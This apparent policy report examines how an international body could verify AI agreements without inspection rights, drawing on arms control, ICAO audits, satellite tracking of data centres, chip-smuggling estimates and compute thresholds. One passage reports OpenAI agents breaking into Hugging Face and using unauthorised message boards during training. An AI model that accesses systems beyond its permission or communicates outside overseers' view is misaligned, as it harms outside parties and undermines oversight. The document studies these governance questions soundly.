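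The argument works only if disclosure does little harm to those who disclose. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation would. The companies with 5 and then 4 still publish, but the company with 3 would gain only one point over the silent average of 2, so it keeps quiet. Three companies are now silent, and the public cannot tell the middling one from the worst. The American objection to the biological weapons protocol, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), and Anthropic's reason for its redactions both concerned harms of this kind.

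Disclosures must also be checkable. If any company can claim a 5, the worst one will too, so a company gains nothing by claiming it truthfully. China's plutonium figures would be uncheckable even if it resumed sending them.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing on what counts as good news. A company whose AI is rapidly speeding up its own research may want investors, but not regulators, to know.

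Even where all the conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this on 212 students at New York University. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

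Players reported 4s and 5s almost every time, but they reported 2s only 41% of the time and 1s only 6%. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.58, while the other players guessed 2.02 on average, so players lost almost nothing by withholding a 2. The pattern hardly changed over 45 rounds in which nobody learned the hidden numbers, and it appeared again with 120 people at Harvard. Guesses improved when players saw how often others had reported each number. When a further experiment revealed the true number after every round, players moved towards full disclosure.

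Outsiders rarely get that kind of feedback about governments or AI companies. It took eleven years and a change of government to learn part of what Assad's officials had left out. Jin and colleagues also review other theories about why firms keep quiet, including that some avoid collecting data that others might later demand, and that some withhold good news because their silence would be harder to explain when the news turned bad. An AI company that published a figure for its research speed every quarter would attract attention the first time it stopped.

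### What counts of treaty clauses can show

Case studies cannot show how common an arrangement is. The best source for that is a database of arms control agreements since 1817 at Uppsala University in Sweden, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The centre released the database in June 2024 and extended it a year later. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days searching it for lessons about AI, and several teams published short analyses.

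The database supplied the 99 compliance mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted in 33 treaties. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, lists 31 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms, but the difference does not affect the main percentages, which are shares of mechanisms, not of agreements.

In two-party treaties, the parties nearly always inspect each other. In treaties among many states, 26% of the mechanisms use a body that the treaty created, such as the OPCW, and 21% use an existing one, such as the IAEA. The rest leave inspection to the members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues find that international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other look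 more closely at particular items.

International bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of all mechanisms. The paper concludes that an institution's credibility matters most when states are at odds. That may be right, but the database records what treaties permit, and the best-known challenge inspection mechanism has never been used. South Africa's standing invitation, which produced some of the best results of any case, was not a treaty clause.

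Scores that combine several features have further problems. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether a state can block it. The 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scores highest at 58.69, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scores 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The ranking depends on the weights, which the researchers chose and readers can change. Whatever the weights, the scores would not show that Iran stopped allowing the deal's extra inspections five years after they began.

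*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) finds no oversight of any kind in nearly 40% of the full set of 128 agreements. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. However, that count covers only new agreements, so it misses the additional protocols to existing agreements that dozens of countries, including South Africa and the United States, brought into force in the 2000s.

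*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common fear that strict inspection will scare states away by comparing how many states signed each agreement with how many went on to ratify it. Treaties with more verification had a slightly smaller gap, though the link was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but negotiators may already have removed whatever would have driven states off. *Signed but Not Sealed* also warns that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

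### How aviation audits became compulsory

Voluntary access sometimes becomes a duty, and civil aviation is the clearest example. Each government is supposed to supervise its own airlines, pilots and aircraft under standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. By the early 1990s, its members worried that some governments were failing to do so, and ICAO had no way to find out.

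In 1996 ICAO began assessing countries at their request, with money that members gave voluntarily. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that the agency carried out 67 assessments within two years and gave the results only to the country assessed. The assessments covered the licensing of pilots and other staff, airline operations and the airworthiness of aircraft. ICAO regarded these areas as "exportable" because a badly supervised airline also lands in other countries.

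The assessments confirmed a worldwide problem. In November 1997, the heads of national aviation authorities discussed the findings in Montreal and recommended compulsory audits. The member states agreed in October 1998, and the new programme started on 1 January 1999. Warwick, reporting on the 1998 assembly, described the programme as giving ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, over all 185 members. Every government had to sign the same memorandum unchanged, and ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget.

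Members agreed that nobody should use the audits for anything but safety, so that competitors could not exploit them, as FlightGlobal reported at the time. Disclosure widened gradually from 1999, when all members gained access to a summary of each audit. A few years later they could see the whole report. In 2006 the national authorities agreed to put results on a public website, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. ICAO completed its 1,000th audit or related activity in March 2023.

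Several things made this easier than it would be for weapons. Members had already accepted the standards, and each gained from knowing that other countries' aircraft were safe. A weak licensing office is embarrassing, but a government seldom needs to hide it from an enemy. The voluntary round was also short and produced comparable findings from 67 countries, so members knew they had a common problem before they voted.

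Other regimes tightened only in part, usually after a shock. SARS led to a wider duty to report outbreaks but no right of entry, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to an additional protocol that is still optional. Governments seem more willing to accept a duty to report than a duty to admit inspectors, especially when a site contains something that gives them an advantage over others.

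### When voluntary schemes delay stronger rules

Voluntary access may also make a legal duty less likely by persuading people that they do not need one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments about the environment with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Universal membership, which diplomats usually count as a success, could therefore weaken demand for a law the most.

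In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another, the government saves on administration when companies can regulate themselves, but action comes later. The delay would matter less if companies kept their promises. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues cite an assessment of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, which found average compliance of 53%.

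Weak access may still be a reasonable starting point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws on three kinds of nuclear agreement and recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI early, with legal authorities and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. It also calls for ways to check computer hardware without exposing private data, which would make honest hosts less likely to refuse.

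The aviation record is compatible with both views. ICAO's voluntary scheme led to a stronger one within three years because members used its results to decide what to do next. The plutonium reports to the IAEA began at about the same time and are still voluntary.

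## What an AI body without inspection rights could learn

An international AI body that relied on voluntary access could still learn a good deal about the physical side of the industry, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced chips. It would learn much less about what companies do with those chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking on AI development into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected state's approval, and those that need special rules for chips. A body without inspection rights could use the first group freely but would have to ask for the other two.

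| Question | Main sources without a right of entry | How surely the body could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | Well for the biggest, poorly for small ones |
| How many advanced chips does a state hold? | Sales figures, trade records, smuggling cases | To within a factor of about two |
| What can a released model do? | The body's own tests | Well for the abilities it finds, but it may miss others |
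| What can an unreleased model do? | Company reports, invited evaluators | Only as far as the company allows |
| Did a training run break an agreed limit? | Estimates of chips and power, leaks | Seldom, except where the known chips are too few |
| Did a company hide a serious incident? | Victims, whistleblowers, intelligence | Sometimes, if the incident did harm outside the company |
| How fast is AI speeding up AI research? | Internal data shown to invited evaluators | Roughly if the company cooperates, otherwise hardly at all |

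### Data centres from above

Epoch AI, a research group, already runs a public database of AI data centres, though it has no right to enter them. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually start with a news report or company announcement and then search satellite images of the area. They look for large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack.

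Analysts can also use the number and size of a building's cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that, roughly how much power the computers inside draw. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Dividing a site's power draw by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. If the computers at a site draw 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1,000 watts, or about 1,740 with its share of the other equipment, the site holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the real number of chips could easily be from 41,000 to 80,000. Some errors are larger, as when analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which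 was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the first 13 sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

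The missing sites are probably harder to find. Many draw less than 100 megawatts. Most of the sites already in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Analysts who find a building may still not know which company is using it, because AI developers often rent computing power under secret agreements.

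Images are still a useful check on what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August, although the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures".

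In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. The company removed some after residents complained. The photographs were taken from an aeroplane, and an international body would need a country's permission to fly one over its territory. Satellites need no permission, but the Federation of American Scientists considers their images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or monitoring their activity once they are running.

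### Chips that go missing

Analysts estimate a country's chips by adding up legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. They convert different models into equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, so the number physically in China is smaller.

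Estimates of smuggling are among the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results roughly agree, which is reassuring, but some of the same chips may appear in the evidence for both.

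The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If they had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, for example, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%.

Trade records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. IAEA analysts look for similar mismatches in nuclear trade.

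An international body would have to treat some of this evidence with care. Many of the largest smuggling allegations come from American prosecutors, and the US government has an interest in how the world sees China's chip supply. Who owns chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on.

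### Models on and off the market

An AI body without inspection rights could test any model whose weights are public, as the American testing centre CAISI did with DeepSeek's. It could also buy access to commercial models, but it would have to test them with the company's safeguards in place, and the company could change the model or close the account.

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as a general problem of verification. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it may have to give outsiders extensive access to prove that it has none. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep parts of their tests secret so that developers cannot prepare models to pass them.

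For unreleased models, the body would depend on company reports and on evaluators such as METR, whose access the companies control. Published papers would help it follow research methods, but a company can withhold its most valuable methods. The body might not know that a model exists. Harack and colleagues write that most details of AI development are "invisible by default".

### A limit on training

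Suppose governments agreed that nobody should train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without permission. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes this figure as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a company got 40% of that in practice, the number of days it would need on 50,000 chips would be

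10²⁶ / (50,000 × 0.4 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 29.

If the body knew of a site with 50,000 such chips, it would therefore know that the site's owner could break the limit within a month. It would not know whether the owner had done so, because the owner could have used the chips that month to answer customers' questions instead. A site with 1,000 chips would need about four years, so the body could be fairly confident that no such site had broken the limit alone in its first year.

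A company could also divide the work among ten sites with 5,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues assume that this will reduce efficiency only slightly, and note that Google has already trained a model across several data centres. They also assume that better algorithms will keep letting developers do more with the same number of calculations, so a limit that seemed strict one year might be too loose the next.

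Power use, heat and network traffic can give clues about what a data centre is doing, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out. But Harack and colleagues warn that even analysts with detailed data on chip use struggle to tell one kind of work from another.

They conclude that nobody can reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments probably could after about five years of serious effort. In their proposed method, hardware on the chips or in the network produces a short code for each piece of data involved in a computation. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The company later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped build and guard. Software there checks the data against the codes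 and tests whether the computation followed the rules, and each side sees only the result.

This could protect trade secrets much better than a visitor with a notebook. But inspectors would still have to examine the hardware at the start and monitor it afterwards. Otherwise, a company could run a forbidden job on machines that produced no codes. Simpler measures need the host's consent too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers joint monitoring of data-centre entrances highly feasible within two years, and suggests that inspectors install cameras inside to check that nobody removes, adds or alters chips.

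### Incidents, insiders and shared secrets

The body would be most likely to discover a hidden incident if it had harmed someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, could have raised the alarm itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training harmed no one outside the company, so it would have been much harder for outsiders to discover.

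Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, as the defector Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Harack and colleagues think whistleblowers are useful when the stakes are fairly low, but unreliable against a determined state, which could restrict sensitive work to loyal staff and keep everyone else away from inspectors. The body also could not protect a whistleblower from prosecution at home.

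Member states could share intelligence from intercepted messages or informants. But governments may hold evidence back to protect their sources, as they may have done over chemical weapons and the origin of COVID-19. The United States and China would probably have the most useful intelligence on AI, and each has an interest in making the other look bad. The AI body could use such intelligence to decide where to look, but it would need other evidence before publishing a finding.

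A company has little reason to report an incident if all it gets in return is bad publicity. The IAEA's emergency centre gives countries more reason to report, since it spreads information quickly and lets them ask for help. Wasil suggests a similar centre for AI. Companies might report many incidents that they could not handle alone, but probably fewer of those they would rather keep private.

Outsiders can track how quickly released models improve, but they need internal records and interviews to learn how much of the improvement comes from AI doing research. METR had both at Anthropic and could still give only a rough estimate. An international body without comparable access could do little more than repeat the companies' own figures.

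An AI body without inspection rights might find it easier to get invited into a data centre. Harack and colleagues expect such visits to reveal few secrets, because an inspector would mostly see the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected. They advise governments to keep military hardware elsewhere so that it does not become a reason to refuse a visit. But there are millions of AI chips, so inspectors could not check them all frequently, and they would learn little about other sites by visiting one the host had chosen.

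### Twenty-four tools from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for an equivalent of each for AI model development and for computing power. Krawec rates these equivalents, taking into account how hard each would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

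A database of publicly available information gets a high rating. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks them by relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their countries. Independent researchers could build a similar database about AI without asking any government or company for permission.

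Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, or send it more often. AI companies could similarly publish incident reports, detailed safety test results and summaries of the computing power they use. Many already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, but they would have to agree to publish more.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating. For these, companies would confidentially list every chip, server and piece of network equipment in a data centre, much as nuclear plants list their uranium. Krawec thinks this would work only if an international body had the power to demand the lists.

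These ratings measure how easily each tool could be introduced, not how much it would reveal. The database is the easiest to introduce partly because it contains only information that is already public, and Krawec accepts that it would be incomplete. An inventory would reveal far more, so companies would be less willing to supply one.

Krawec also recommends copying the way the IAEA compares information from states, from its own inspectors and from other sources. An AI body without inspection rights would lack most of the information that inspectors collect. It could still compare a company's declared computing power with satellite images and chip sales, and ask the company about any large difference.

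### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because a kilogram that leaves one store must go somewhere else. But a company can copy a model's weights and still have the original, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has made a copy. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them and nobody can copy them as they would a file.

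AI capability is also harder to measure than uranium, which IAEA inspectors can weigh without judging whether it is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous as well as whether it exists.

An AI inspector may also have to deal with several hosts at once. One company may own a data centre, another may rent the chips, and the government controls who enters the country. A treaty would bind the government, which would then need laws requiring the companies to cooperate. According to the draft treaty, governments already monitor some private commercial sites continuously, so having several hosts is more a practical difficulty than a new question of principle.

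An AI body's rules would quickly become outdated. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect important AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. They also report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. An AI body could borrow staff or use AI to do some of the checking, but METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that people would have to check the AI's work.

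In other ways AI is easier to observe. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many stages of the AI supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the chips themselves. Five American companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a body could learn about most of it by persuading relatively few firms to cooperate.

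The largest sites are also becoming easier to spot. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks outsiders could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. They might also never notice a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Switching it off could take minutes, while a state that decides to build a nuclear bomb usually needs months or years.

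### Four views on what to build

Some researchers want an "IAEA for AI". Belfield proposes an agency that would build on the existing network of national institutes, begin by testing models, and later try out data-centre inspections. It would also share the benefits of AI, and only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips. The draft treaty goes further and would ban the largest training runs. Its inspectors could limit the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones.

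The promise of chips would be a strong incentive for countries that import them, but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and for China, which is building its own supply. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades and to start among allies. Brundage adds that even rivals may accept a few basic standards, since none of them wants AI to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. But Brundage warns that such an agency could not prevent a crisis by itself. Iran, for example, was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it.

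Krawec's recommendations point to a more modest start, with an open database and voluntary reporting. Regular reports would give outsiders something to check. But companies would leave out whatever embarrassed them most, and their reports might persuade governments that a law was unnecessary. Krawec sees the threat of legislation as a way to get companies to report more. This is reasonable as long as governments are prepared to legislate, and aviation's voluntary safety assessments did lead to compulsory ones. If companies don't believe the threat, they have little reason to report bad news.

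Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to avoid the problem that has kept the chemical weapons challenge inspection unused, which is that one government has to accuse another. In their design, a monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection.

False alarms could be common. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and that the system flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 4 violators and about 50 innocent sites. Hosts might soon lose patience, and a company that knew what level of power use triggers a flag could stay just below it. But if most flagged sites are innocent, a visit carries little stigma, which should make it easier to accept.

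An automatic trigger does not give anyone permission to enter, but a body without inspection rights could use one to send a question automatically, with a deadline for the answer, and announce publicly if none came. WHO already asks governments about rumours of disease in much this way. A question would reveal less than an inspection, but states might agree to it much sooner.

Others doubt that any such body is worth pursuing. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Neither the United States nor China has shown much willingness to admit inspectors, which is a simpler reason for doubt. If both kept inspectors out, the agency might spend years examining countries with few advanced chips while giving the public the false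 impression that someone was overseeing AI.

But a body could count data centres, test released models and compare trade records without entering either country, and most governments cannot easily do all this themselves. Sceptics can reply that Epoch AI and others already do much of it, and have no member states that might try to suppress an awkward finding. An international body would therefore have to offer something private researchers cannot, such as the standing to formally question a government and to report publicly if it does not answer.
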